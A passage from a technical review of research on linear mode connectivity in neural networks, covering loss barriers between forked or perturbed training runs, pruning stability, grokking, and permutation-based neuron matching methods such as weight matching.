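| VGG-16 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | no |
| VGG-16, low | 5.5% | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.1 | yes |
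| VGG-16, warmup | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.1 | yes |
| ResNet-50 | 30% | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.1 | no |
| Inception-v3 | 30% | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.2 | no |

The subnetworks from magnitude pruning matched the full network's accuracy in exactly the cases where they were stable. Some of these matches are less impressive because the changed learning rate also lowered the full network's accuracy. The low-rate ResNet-20 subnetwork reached 89.0%, barely above the standard-rate subnetwork, which reached 88.5% but failed to match its full network. The low-rate subnetwork did have about half as many weights.

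When Frankle and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their values at step k instead of step 0, the four failing subnetworks became stable, and they reached full accuracy at close to the same k. This happened at step 500 for ResNet-20, step 1,000 for VGG-16, epoch 5 for ResNet-50 and epoch 6 for Inception-v3. The two ImageNet subnetworks became stable far earlier than the full networks did. Copies of a stable subnetwork also made more similar predictions. Two copies of the pruned ResNet-20 disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images after a reset to step 0 and about 350 after a reset to step 1,000. These counts are half and 21% of the maximum possible at the copies' error rate in each case.

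The link between stability and accuracy holds only for very sparse networks. A full ResNet-20 reaches full accuracy even though copies forked at step 0 have a huge barrier between them. With milder pruning, even randomly pruned subnetworks could match the full network's accuracy. The steps at which magnitude-pruned subnetworks became stable and accurate coincided when 51.2% to 13.4% of the weights remained in ResNet-20, and 6.9% to 1.5% in VGG-16. Below these ranges, the subnetworks eventually became too sparse to reach full accuracy from any reset point. Stability didn't guarantee full accuracy either, since randomly pruned LeNets had only a slight rise in error along the path but were less accurate than the full network. A very sparse network may have few good solutions, so that noise which can send it to different solutions also sends it to worse ones, but the experiment doesn't test this.

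### The first few epochs

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured what else changes in a network around the time it becomes stable. They forked ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and found that the error barrier fell to nearly zero once the copies shared the first two to five epochs of training. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues' figure of 2,000 steps, which is about five epochs.

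Their main measurement concerns the network's tangent kernel. For small changes in the weights, a network's output is approximately linear in those changes:

f(x; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + J(x)Δ

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The tangent kernel is κ(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ. It describes how far a small training step on example x′ moves the output for example x. In extremely wide networks trained with small learning rates, the kernel hardly changes during training, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In ordinary networks it does change, and Fort and colleagues tracked how fast by comparing kernels 0.4 epochs apart.

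The kernel changed quickly during the few epochs in which the barrier disappeared, then kept changing at a slow, constant speed. A drop in the learning rate could not explain the slowdown, because the same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate.

They also trained networks normally up to some epoch, then replaced them with their linear approximation and continued training that. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearising at initialisation. Matching a fully trained network took 30 to 90 epochs of normal training out of 200. If a network really were linear in its weights, no barrier could arise between its copies, as with logistic regression, and some proofs about linear connectivity start from this fact. But ResNet-20 became stable long before its linear approximation could match the fully trained network.

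The timing agrees much better when the learning rate is very small. Fort and colleagues compared linearised training with normal training at the lowest learning rate that still converged in 1,000 epochs. Normal training did better only if the comparison started in the first few epochs, and its advantage disappeared along with the barrier. This suggests that once a network is stable, a linear model describes training well at very small learning rates, though not at the usual ones.

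The two research groups disagree on whether copies forked later make more similar predictions. Fort and colleagues found that they do, even after the barrier had reached zero. Frankle and colleagues counted the images that two unpruned copies classified differently and found about the same number for nearly every fork point. Fort and colleagues divided their count by the disagreement expected if the copies' errors were independent, but this can't account for the difference, because each copy is fully trained and so ends with about the same accuracy. The studies also used different ranges of fork points and different learning-rate schedules, and either might matter.

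### Curvature between stable copies

Di Carlo and colleagues found the curvature bump, which outlasts the loss barrier, between forked copies of ResNet-20 on both CIFAR datasets and of the much deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. They measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is how sharply the loss bends in the direction where it bends most. For both loss and curvature, they took the ratio of the highest to the lowest value on the line between the copies. This ratio was larger for the loss when the copies forked early, and larger for the curvature when they forked later.

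To explain why curvature matters when the loss is flat, they use a valley with a level floor and walls of varying steepness, V(x, y) = ½g(y)x². Here y is the position along the floor and x the distance from its centre. Without noise, a particle on the floor stays where it is. Noise of strength T knocks it sideways, and its mean squared distance from the centre settles at T/g(y). The walls push back, and where they grow steeper along the valley, part of that push points along the floor. The average force is proportional to

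−T·g′(y)/g(y)

so the particle drifts toward the wider part of the valley. Di Carlo and colleagues call a narrow stretch between two wide ones an entropic barrier. In SGD, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so less noisy training produces a weaker force.

Such a force would explain the drift in their experiments on curved low-loss paths, in which they moved the weights back onto the path every 15 steps. The drift continued even when it slightly increased the loss, and it was stronger with momentum or with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

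However, the drift experiment used curved paths between independent runs, not the lines between forked copies. For forked copies, the only evidence for the force is the curvature profile. If the force also acts there, SGD would be unlikely to move one copy to the other, even with no loss barrier between them.

### Copies trained on different data

Hepburn and colleagues extended Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment to harder image datasets and deeper networks. They split MNIST or CIFAR-10 into two halves with equal numbers of each class and trained one copy of the network on each half. When they held the SGD noise fixed, the two copies saw the same sequence of labels but different images.

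With small batches of 32 images, different data orders were enough to create a loss barrier between copies of a deep network. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.05, and accuracy fell by 43 percentage points along the straight line between the two copies' weights. With batches of 1,024 images, the barrier was 0.0 and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Perceptrons with one hidden layer had no loss barrier even with small batches.

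Hepburn and colleagues attribute the effect of batch size to the scale of the noise in training, for which they use the formula

g = ε(N/B − 1)

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. For half of CIFAR-10, N is 25,000, and going from B = 32 to B = 1,024 makes g about 33 times smaller. They treat the difference between the two halves as one more source of noise in the gradient, which large batches and small learning rates dampen.

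The examples each copy sees also matter, but the formula has no term for them. In a second experiment, one copy trained on 20% of the images from the first five classes and 80% of those from the other five, and the other copy trained on the rest. The table gives results for batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The second figure in each pair is the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

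| Network and dataset | Balanced halves: barrier, accuracy | 20/80 halves: barrier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, MNIST | 0.0, −0.1 | 1.9, −72.8 |
| ResNet-22, CIFAR-10 | 0.15, −1.2 | 1.95, −29.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.0, −1.2 | 0.0, +1.6 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.27, −24.6 | 0.29, −27.6 |

The imbalance separated the ResNet copies but hardly affected the VGG copies. Differences in SGD noise alone do not explain the ResNet result, because the ResNet copies trained on balanced halves also had different noise. Hepburn and colleagues suggest that residual connections make the network more sensitive to differences in the data by carrying low-level information forward, but they did not test this directly.

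Nagarajan and Kolter's result is also hard to reconcile with the noise formula. Their batch size of 1 gives the largest g possible for a given learning rate and dataset, yet the loss stayed flat along the line between their deep perceptrons. Hepburn and colleagues trained perceptrons with three hidden layers on halves of MNIST in batches of 32, and measured a mean barrier of 2.35 and an 18-point drop in accuracy. Their networks had 256 to 512 neurons per layer instead of 1,024, and they used Adam instead of plain SGD. The extra width probably helped keep Nagarajan and Kolter's barrier low, since wider networks tend to have lower barriers, but no experiment has compared the two set-ups directly.

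Even the scaling of the input pixels can determine whether there is a barrier. For a perceptron with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, switching from pixel values centred on zero to values between 0 and 1 raised the barrier from 0.0 to 0.4 and the accuracy drop from 3.5 to 15 points. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activity within every batch, lowered the barrier to 0.05.

Loss and accuracy also gave different results when Hepburn and colleagues trained copies of another network on satellite images taken at different wavelengths of light. The loss barriers were close to zero, but the networks between the copies were less precise, especially when the wavelengths were far apart.

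Linearly connected networks also share more mistakes than networks trained from different initialisations. Two ResNet-22 models from a connected line gave the same wrong answer on about 20% of test images, compared with about 10% for two models from different initialisations. A majority vote was right 71.2% of the time with the connected models and 77.5% with the independent ones. Independent runs therefore make better ensembles, though they take more training.

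### Why the fork point does not identify a cause

Instability analysis finds the point in training after which copies trained with different SGD noise reach linearly connected solutions. Around that point in ResNet-20, the error falls from 90% to about 25%, the tangent kernel begins to change more slowly, and the weights move away from their initial values. Any of these changes could make the network stable, or they could all result from something else.

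In a 2022 study that forms a chapter of the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis and colleagues tested whether the network enters a convex region of the loss surface. They trained several copies that shared the early part of training and found low loss throughout the convex hull of the endpoints, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This is stronger than LMC between pairs. But simple measures of convexity showed no obvious change at the point where training commits to this region. The endpoints of one hull were each accurate but had only a small number of correct predictions in common.

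The point in training after which the copies end up linearly connected depends on the chosen barrier threshold and on whether one measures the barrier on training or test data, as with Inception-v3. It also depends on the training recipe, since a smaller learning rate or a larger batch can remove the barrier.

The copies also receive different noise at every step after the fork, so the experiment can't show which steps matter or how small a difference is enough to separate two networks. To test this, Kwok and colleagues changed the weights only once and kept all other noise identical. Most of the forks above also start from networks trained for only a few epochs on one dataset, and copies of a large pretrained model may behave differently.

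A barrier between two forked copies could mean that they learned different things, or that they learned much the same things but with some neurons in swapped roles. Frankle and colleagues compared the copies without reordering their neurons, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

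## What makes copies of one network diverge

A barrier between forked copies could come from one early difference that training magnifies, or it could require new differences throughout training. Kwok and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by perturbing the weights only once.

### One perturbation, then identical training

If an experimenter fixes the random seeds and forces the hardware to compute deterministically, training becomes a fixed rule that turns starting weights into final weights. The experiment uses this as follows:

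1. Train a network to step t, which gives the weights θₜ.
2. Make two copies and add a perturbation to one of them, θ′ₜ = θₜ + σε, where ε is a random vector of standard length and σ sets the size of the change.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same batches, in the same order, with the same augmentation.
4. Measure how far apart the finished networks are.

Without a perturbation, the two networks were identical after training. Any difference in the main experiment must therefore have grown from the single change at step t, and the size of the difference reflects how sensitive the network was at that step.

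Kwok and colleagues argue that the result is a lower bound on the instability of ordinary training, which keeps adding new noise. This is an assumption, since new noise could in principle push two copies back together. But it held when they tested it on ResNet-20, where a perturbation the size of one step of SGD noise gave lower barriers than training the copies with separate noise from step t onward.

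The experiments used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation is the gradient on a newly drawn batch, so it resembles one extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation consists of independent random numbers with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer's neurons. The initial weights are drawn the same way, so no layer is changed disproportionately. For both kinds, σ = 0.01 means a perturbation about 1% the size of the initial weights.

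They compared the finished networks in four ways:

- **Weight distance** is the length of the difference between the two weight vectors.
- **The loss barrier** is the interpolated barrier in training loss, measured at 11 points.
- **The barrier after alignment** is the same quantity after weight matching, an algorithm that reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's.
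- **Similarity of activations** compares the outputs of the last block of layers on the same 1,000 examples. The measure, Angular CKA, asks whether the two networks treat the same pairs of examples as alike. It is an angle, 0 for a perfect match and π/2 for no similarity, and reordering the neurons doesn't affect it.

### A single weight is enough

The main experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, with a learning rate that rises over the first 500. At step 0, a batch perturbation of 0.01% of the initial weights produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then perturbed fewer and fewer weights, down to one in about a million, changed by roughly a ten-thousandth of its typical initial size. This still produced a barrier, although the change is far smaller than the noise from non-deterministic hardware.

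In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 twice with identical settings, except that in one run they changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows. The test accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, though both networks ended at about 90%. Perturbed linear models stayed close to their unperturbed counterparts throughout training, which suggests that the sensitivity comes from having several layers.

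Sensitivity to perturbations falls quickly during training. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same small perturbations at step 125, 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial weights' size left a barrier. Frankle and colleagues could locate the point at which a network withstands SGD noise, and varying the size of the perturbation shows that stability keeps increasing after that point.

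The direction of a perturbation matters more later in training. At step 0, batch and Gaussian perturbations both caused high barriers. Later, the networks tolerated Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size, so results from SGD noise may not hold for other perturbations.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran nearly the same experiment with a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. For VGG-16, they found a substantial barrier in test loss only if they perturbed the network within the first 2,500 steps and compared the copies after that point. For ResNet-20, the change came at about 100 to 500 steps. In both networks, the tangent kernel stopped changing rapidly around the time of this change, consistent with Fort and colleagues' findings for forked copies.

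Summers and Dinneen used a different measure and found that sensitivity to randomness declines much more slowly during training. They trained ResNet-14s identically for some number of epochs, then let one source of randomness vary, and recorded how much final accuracy differed across 100 runs. The spread was nearly as large when the randomness began after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it began at the start, and it shrank only gradually when the randomness began later. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the barrier results, because linearly connected networks can still make different predictions.

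### How the gap grows

A simple theory of small differences predicts exponential growth. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the gap δ between two copies to approximately

(I − ηH)δ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures. In a direction with curvature h, each step therefore multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, the gap shrinks if h is between 0 and 20 and grows otherwise. At h = −1 it grows by 10% per step, or about 14,000-fold in 100 steps. The final gap should also be proportional to the size of the original perturbation.

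Neither prediction held for ResNet-20. The weight distance and the barrier both increased during training, but not exponentially, and the curves for different values of σ were almost indistinguishable. Brief exponential growth that soon levelled off could also make the curves coincide, and a plot covering 25,000 steps might not show it. Summers and Dinneen's accuracy gaps over the first three epochs look like this kind of growth, though they come from one pair of runs.

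*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) also found exponential separation over short periods. It measured the share of starting points with a positive local Lyapunov exponent, which means that nearby training runs initially separate exponentially. This share approached 100% at the learning rate that reached 90% validation accuracy in the fewest epochs. Fast training and high sensitivity to the starting point may therefore occur together.

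Weight distance predicts the barrier in only some networks. In the ResNet-20 experiments, the logarithm of the barrier rose roughly linearly with the final distance between the copies. Kwok and colleagues found little or no such relation in fine-tuned BERT language models. Hepburn and colleagues found that two multilayer perceptrons with nearly perpendicular weight vectors can still have LMC, while deeper ResNet and VGG copies had barriers despite very similar weights.

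### Reordered copies or different solutions

In their full study, Kwok and colleagues found that weight matching did not reduce the barriers between perturbed ResNet-20 copies that started with identical weights at all, although the same kind of matching usually lowers the barrier between independent runs at least somewhat. They concluded that the copies had learned different functions rather than reordered versions of the same solution. Their 2024 workshop paper had conjectured a link between a network's sensitivity and how easily it can be permuted relative to another network.

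Their activation measurements support this. Earlier and larger perturbations made the last block's outputs less similar, and copies with less similar outputs had higher barriers between them. Reordering alone cannot cause either effect. Averaging the predictions of the original and perturbed networks gave higher test accuracy when their activations differed more. Averaging a network's predictions with those of a reordered copy would not improve accuracy, because the two make the same predictions.

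Summers and Dinneen's ResNet-14s also differed in their predictions. Runs that differed only in the graphics card's low-level arithmetic disagreed on 10.5% of test images, while runs with different initial weights disagreed on 10.7%. Sharing an initialisation and a data order therefore made the predictions hardly more alike.

These results rule out exact reordering, but a permutation that weight matching failed to find might still remove the barrier, since two networks can compute different functions and still have LMC. Weight matching finds only an approximate solution, and it minimizes weight distance rather than the barrier. It may have particular difficulty with copies that share an initialisation, because whatever remains of the initial weights favours leaving each neuron in place.

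Some neurons seem to change places. In the ResNets, weight matching moved more neurons when the copies were further apart or had a higher barrier between them, though the correlation was weak. In the fine-tuned transformers, it moved none.

### Training settings that keep copies together

Altıntaş and colleagues studied why copies forked at step 0 diverge by starting with simple networks on MNIST and adding one complication at a time. They began with linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation function in between. Such a network can only compute functions that logistic regression can, but its loss is not convex in the weights, because averaging two sets of matrices does not average their products. The table gives test error barriers in percentage points for batches of 1,024 images.

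| Weight matrices | SGD, rate 0.01 | Adam, rate 0.001 | Adam, rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logistic regression) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 47.74 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 73.78 | 68.22 |

With SGD, the copies stayed connected even when the network had eight matrices. With Adam, the barrier depended on both depth and learning rate, so the optimizer can separate copies even in a network with no activation functions.

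Nonlinearity raised the barriers for SGD too. Altıntaş and colleagues used an activation function adjustable from linear to ReLU, and barriers rose as it approached ReLU in deeper networks, while networks with a single hidden layer stayed connected. In the single-hidden-layer networks, Adam at the high learning rate gave a test barrier of 2.86 points, which fell to 0.23 when the learning rate rose gradually over the first 10 of 200 epochs. This warm-up affects only the start of training, so the result is more evidence that the early steps determine whether copies stay connected.

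They also tested different kinds of hidden layer. In a locally connected layer, each neuron sees only a small patch of the image and has its own weights. Copies of these networks stayed connected. Convolutional layers, which differ only in that neurons looking at different patches share weights, had higher barriers. Attention, the main operation in transformers, also raised the barrier, but attention layers differ from the others in more than weight sharing. Harder datasets gave higher barriers too, even relative to the networks' accuracy.

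Kwok and colleagues varied the settings for ResNets on CIFAR-10 under a single perturbation. Extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made the networks more stable. Adam made them less stable and pushed the copies further apart in weight space. A wider ResNet-8 with about as many parameters as the ResNet-20 was the most stable, but it was also shallower, so it is unclear which change helped. Adding the longer warm-up made it more stable still but did not remove the barrier from perturbations at step 0.

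The evidence on batch size and weight decay is contradictory. In the main text and on a conference poster, Kwok and colleagues state that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it. In the appendix they state the opposite for both. Their run with larger batches also lasted 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Altıntaş and colleagues found that neither setting had a significant effect on their small networks.

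Hepburn and colleagues' results don't settle whether batch size affects divergence between copies that see identical batches. Their copies trained on different images, and larger batches average out some of that difference. With identical batches that difference is absent, so batch size could affect divergence only by changing how sensitive the network is.

The optimizer can also affect which solutions training reaches. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a narrow two-layer ReLU network for which AdamW (Adam with a modified form of weight decay) and a newer optimizer, Muon, reach separate sets of zero-loss solutions. They prove that a loss barrier lies between the two sets. Because the example compares different optimizers, it doesn't explain why two copies both trained with Adam end up separated.

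### Weight-decay pulses during grokking

It is hard to tell from the experiments so far whether fitting the training data makes copies stable, because both happen as the loss falls. Grokking offers a way to separate the two. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, performs no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then generalizes quite suddenly.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, branched training from saved points on this plateau. They trained small networks on three tasks: deciding whether two numbers are both even or both odd, finding the parity of three hidden bits among 50, and adding numbers modulo 67. Each branch started from the complete saved state, including the optimizer's memory and the random-number generator. They raised or lowered the branch's weight decay, normally 1.5 to 5.0, by 0.05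 to 0.25 for 500 epochs and then restored it. This change lasts for 500 training steps, unlike a single perturbation, but it also leaves the later training conditions unchanged.

They trained 239,260 branches across 70 runs. They compared each branch with its undisturbed run, taking both networks when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test-loss barrier at 51 interpolation points without reordering any neurons.

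Early pulses in weight decay often led to solutions separated by a barrier from the one reached without a pulse, and they changed the time of generalization in no consistent order. As the pulses came later, the barriers fell toward zero. Later pulses still affected timing, but in a consistent way, with more weight decay making generalization happen sooner and less making it happen later.

In one run on the first task, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,625. The timing effects became orderly around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, and the barriers dropped rapidly at about the same time. The copies could therefore still diverge for thousands of epochs after the network had fitted the data, and they became stable while test accuracy was still at chance. But in modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the timing effects became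 orderly.

A later pulse, like a later fork, leaves branches less time to separate. Lin and Wang therefore compared pulses 500 epochs apart in three runs and followed both sets of branches for several thousand epochs. The branches from the earlier pulses clearly moved away from the undisturbed run in the directions of their weight updates, while those from the later pulses largely followed it. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to explain why the later branches stayed close in these runs, although the comparison uses a two-dimensional projection of the updates.

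The runs for two of the tasks were also not a random sample. For the first, Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks, found 105 with a long plateau and a sharp rise, and analysed 30 of those. For the bit task they kept 24 of 508. They did not screen runs for modular addition, where the pattern was most consistent across runs. The data include no barrier for branches that never reached 95% accuracy, and some runs of the first task had many such branches.

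Lin and Wang repeated the experiment on addition modulo 97 with an ℓ₁ penalty, which pushes weights toward exactly zero. The barrier in training loss fell late in the plateau, as in the weight-decay experiments, but the barrier in test loss was close to zero for most of the period they scanned.

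## Matching the neurons of independently trained networks

Reordering neurons did not lower the barriers between Kwok and colleagues' perturbed copies, which shared an initialisation. Reordering helps much more with independently trained networks, whose neurons start in unrelated orders.

### The permutation conjecture

Entezari and colleagues first measured barriers between independent runs without reordering the neurons. On CIFAR-10, the average barrier on training data was 0.49 for a perceptron with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and 0.31 for a convolutional network with two layers. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18 it was about 0.90, so the midpoint network did no better than random guessing. In the shallow networks, the barrier rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, and then fell. Adding layers raised the barrier quickly.

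Their conjecture is that most SGD solutions belong to a set of networks whose neurons can be reordered so that no loss barrier remains between any two of them. The formal version states that, above some width, such a set exists for every network and a training run ends in it with high probability. They proved only a limited version, for networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation.

Each network in the set gets one ordering of its neurons, which has to work with all the other networks at once. Most experiments compare two networks at a time, so they test the weaker claim that every pair has a suitable reordering.

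### An indirect test on 3,000 networks

Finding the right ordering is hard, so Entezari and colleagues looked for evidence that did not require it. They trained more than 3,000 networks, covering four architectures, four image datasets and many widths and depths, and measured the barriers between runs with different random seeds. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the neurons of one trained network and measured the barriers between the shuffled copies.

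The conjecture is true of the shuffled copies by construction, since undoing the shuffle removes the barrier. If barriers between real solutions behave the same way, real solutions may also differ mainly in neuron order. In perceptrons and shallow convolutional networks, the two sets of barriers were very similar. Both rose and then fell with width, and both grew with depth.

Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same result could appear if the conjecture were false. Training might find several different kinds of solution, each with its own reordered copies. The barriers between copies of one solution could then be as high as those between solutions of different kinds, because averaging two unrelated neurons does damage whether or not they come from the same network. The comparison is even weaker for VGG and ResNet, because both sets of barriers were already at the level of random guessing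 and could hardly have differed.

Entezari and colleagues also searched directly for good orderings. Trying them all is infeasible, since even one layer of 24 neurons has about 6.2 × 10²³ orderings. They used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate and keeps the ones that help. It also keeps some harmful changes, often at first and rarely later, so that it can escape from poor candidates. They swapped neurons within layers and scored each candidate by the training error of the averaged network.

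With two networks, the search brought the barrier close to zero for MNIST perceptrons with one hidden layer, and for some with two or four layers of 1,024 neurons. It did not lower the barrier for VGG or ResNet. When it had to reorder the neurons of five networks together, it hardly lowered the barriers. The search was slow, taking nearly three hours on one graphics card for 50,000 steps, and more steps would probably have helped. For a layer of 16 neurons, the barrier fell from 0.47 after 10 steps to 0.19 after 1,000 and 0.055 after 50,000.

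### Pairing neurons as an assignment problem

A faster approach is to identify which neurons do the same job in the two networks, then line them up. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this to find out whether different networks learn the same features. They trained four similar image classifiers on ImageNet from different initialisations, and computed the correlation between the outputs of each unit in one network and every unit in the same layer of another. They then needed a rule for pairing units based on these correlations.

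Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the table gives the similarity between each neuron of network A and each neuron of network B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **A3** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Repeatedly pairing the two unmatched neurons with the largest entry does not always give the highest total. Here it pairs A1 with B1 (0.9), then A3 with B3 (0.5), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.2), for a total of 1.6. The best pairing is A1 with B2 (0.8), A2 with B1 (0.8) and A3 with B3 (0.5), for a total of 2.1. A1's entry is 0.1 lower than in the first pairing, but A2's is 0.6 higher.

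Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total is called the linear assignment problem. Trying all 3! = 6 pairings works here but not for 512 neurons. Standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best pairing exactly, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons.

Li and colleagues compared this one-to-one matching with a looser rule that matches each neuron in A to its highest-scoring neuron in B. In the example, the looser rule gives 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.2, but it matches both A1 and A2 to B1 and leaves B2 unmatched, so the result is not a permutation. In the real networks, the two rules agreed for most neurons. Where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse.

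They suggest that this happens when two networks use different numbers of units for the same features. If one network uses six filters to represent faces and the other uses five, the sixth has to pair with an almost unrelated filter. Even under the looser rule, correlations in the first layer ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had no good counterpart under any reordering.

### Activation matching

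Ainsworth and colleagues turned neuron pairing into three methods for removing loss barriers. The simplest, activation matching, follows the same idea as Li and colleagues' comparison. Let zᴬ(x) and zᴮ(x) be the outputs of one hidden layer in the two networks for input x. The method looks for the permutation P that minimizes

Σₓ ‖zᴬ(x) − P zᴮ(x)‖²

Expanding the square gives ‖zᴬ‖² + ‖zᴮ‖² − 2 zᴬ·Pzᴮ for each input. Reordering a vector doesn't change its length, so only the last term depends on P. Minimizing the distance is therefore the same as maximizing the total similarity of the paired neurons, where the similarity of neuron i in A and neuron j in B is

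Sᵢⱼ = Σₓ zᴬᵢ(x) zᴮⱼ(x)

This is a linear assignment problem like the one in the table. Each layer can be matched separately, because reordering the neurons in one layer leaves the outputs of the others unchanged. The method collects the outputs in one pass over some training data, then solves one assignment problem per layer.

### Weight matching

Weight matching, which Kwok and colleagues used on their perturbed copies, needs no data. It looks for the reordering π of network B's neurons that minimizes ‖θᴬ − π(θᴮ)‖². Reordering again leaves the lengths of the weight vectors unchanged, so this is the same as maximizing the dot product θᴬ·π(θᴮ).

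Here the layers do affect each other, because each reordered weight matrix depends on the permutations on both sides of it. If Aₗ and Bₗ are the weight matrices of the two networks, and Pₗ is the permutation of the neurons that Bₗ feeds into, then reordering changes Bₗ to PₗBₗPₗ₋₁ᵀ. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best set of permutations is NP-hard for networks with at least two hidden layers, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the best one.

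The problem becomes easy if all but one of the permutations are fixed. The similarity matrix for the remaining layer is then

Aₗ Pₗ₋₁ Bₗᵀ + Aₗ₊₁ᵀ Pₗ₊₁ Bₗ₊₁

The first term compares the neurons' incoming weights and the second compares their outgoing weights. This gives the following procedure:

1. Start with every permutation equal to the identity, so that nothing moves.
2. Visit the hidden layers in random order. At each one, build the similarity matrix from the current permutations of its neighbours and solve the assignment problem.
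3. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing.

No step can lower the total similarity, and the number of orderings is finite, so the procedure stops. It may stop at an ordering that no single-layer change can improve but that is not the best overall. The procedure took 3 seconds for a perceptron with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, 33 seconds for a ResNet-50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet-20 with 32 times the usual width. In a handful of trials, Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network's neurons at random, and the procedure undid the shuffle exactly within three or four passes.

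Repeated passes make a large difference in deep networks. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, had already aligned neurons before averaging, by comparing their activations or their incoming weights. Their method treats the pairing as moving mass from one set of neurons to another at the lowest transport cost. It can split a neuron between several partners, so it also works for networks of different widths. They noted that all layers should ideally be aligned jointly, but considered this intractable and aligned them in a single pass from input to output.

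On CIFAR-10, averaging VGG-11 networks gave similar test accuracy after a single pass of Singh and Jaggi's method (86.0%) and after Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching (86.6%). For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Singh and Jaggi's method gave 1.4% and weight matching gave 51.0%. When limited to one pass, weight matching reached only about 7%.

Matching neurons in a single pass from the input can pair the wrong ones. Suppose two networks without activation functions both compute roughly f(x) = x, and each has two neurons in its first hidden layer, with incoming weights of 1 and 1.01. Network A sends its signal only through the neuron with weight 1, and network B only through the neuron with weight 1.01. A single pass compares only the incoming weights, so it pairs 1 with 1 and 1.01 with 1.01. Each pair then contains one used and one unused neuron, and the midpoint network computes about 0.5x.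 Weight matching also compares outgoing weights, so it pairs the two used neurons, and the midpoint network computes 1.005x.

### Learning the permutation

The third method directly minimizes the loss of the midpoint network. A permutation cannot change by a small amount, so there is no gradient to follow. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, a standard trick for training through a step that has no useful derivative.

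The method keeps a free set of weights, θ̃, which starts equal to θᴬ. At each training step it uses weight matching to find the reordering of network B closest to θ̃, averages that reordered network with A, and computes the loss of the average on a batch of data. It then calculates the gradient as if θ̃ had replaced the reordered B in the average, and updates θ̃. Small updates accumulate until the closest reordering changes. The first reordering is therefore the weight-matching solution, and training then searches for a reordering with lower loss.

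This method gave the lowest barriers of the three but required by far the most computation. Its barriers were only slightly lower than those from weight matching, even though weight matching doesn't use the data.

### How far matching lowers the barrier

All three methods gave a zero barrier between independently trained perceptrons on MNIST, though activation matching did slightly worse than the other two. With weight matching and learned matching, the test loss was lower at the midpoint than at either end.

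On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues found no LMC at the standard widths of ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but the barrier shrank as they widened the networks. It reached zero for ResNet-20 at 32 times the standard width, the first such result for independently trained ResNets. A layer's weight count grows with both its input and output widths, so this network has roughly 1,000 times as many weights as the original. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that VGG-16 needs four times the standard width for LMC.

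For ResNet-50 at standard width on ImageNet, weight matching reduced the barrier by 67%. The midpoint network classified 51% of images correctly, compared with about 76% for a normal ResNet-50. Ainsworth and colleagues had to recompute the batch normalization statistics to get this result, because neuron activations vary too little in an averaged network. They hypothesize that a wider ResNet-50 would do better, but did not train one.

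Later tests on CIFAR-100 also found that matching greatly reduced the barrier but did not eliminate it. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that the test-loss barrier between ResNets eight times the standard width was 8.37 without reordering and 1.54 after weight matching. A different matching algorithm lowered it only slightly more, to 1.42. For comparison, a classifier that gives all 100 classes equal probability has a loss of about 4.6.

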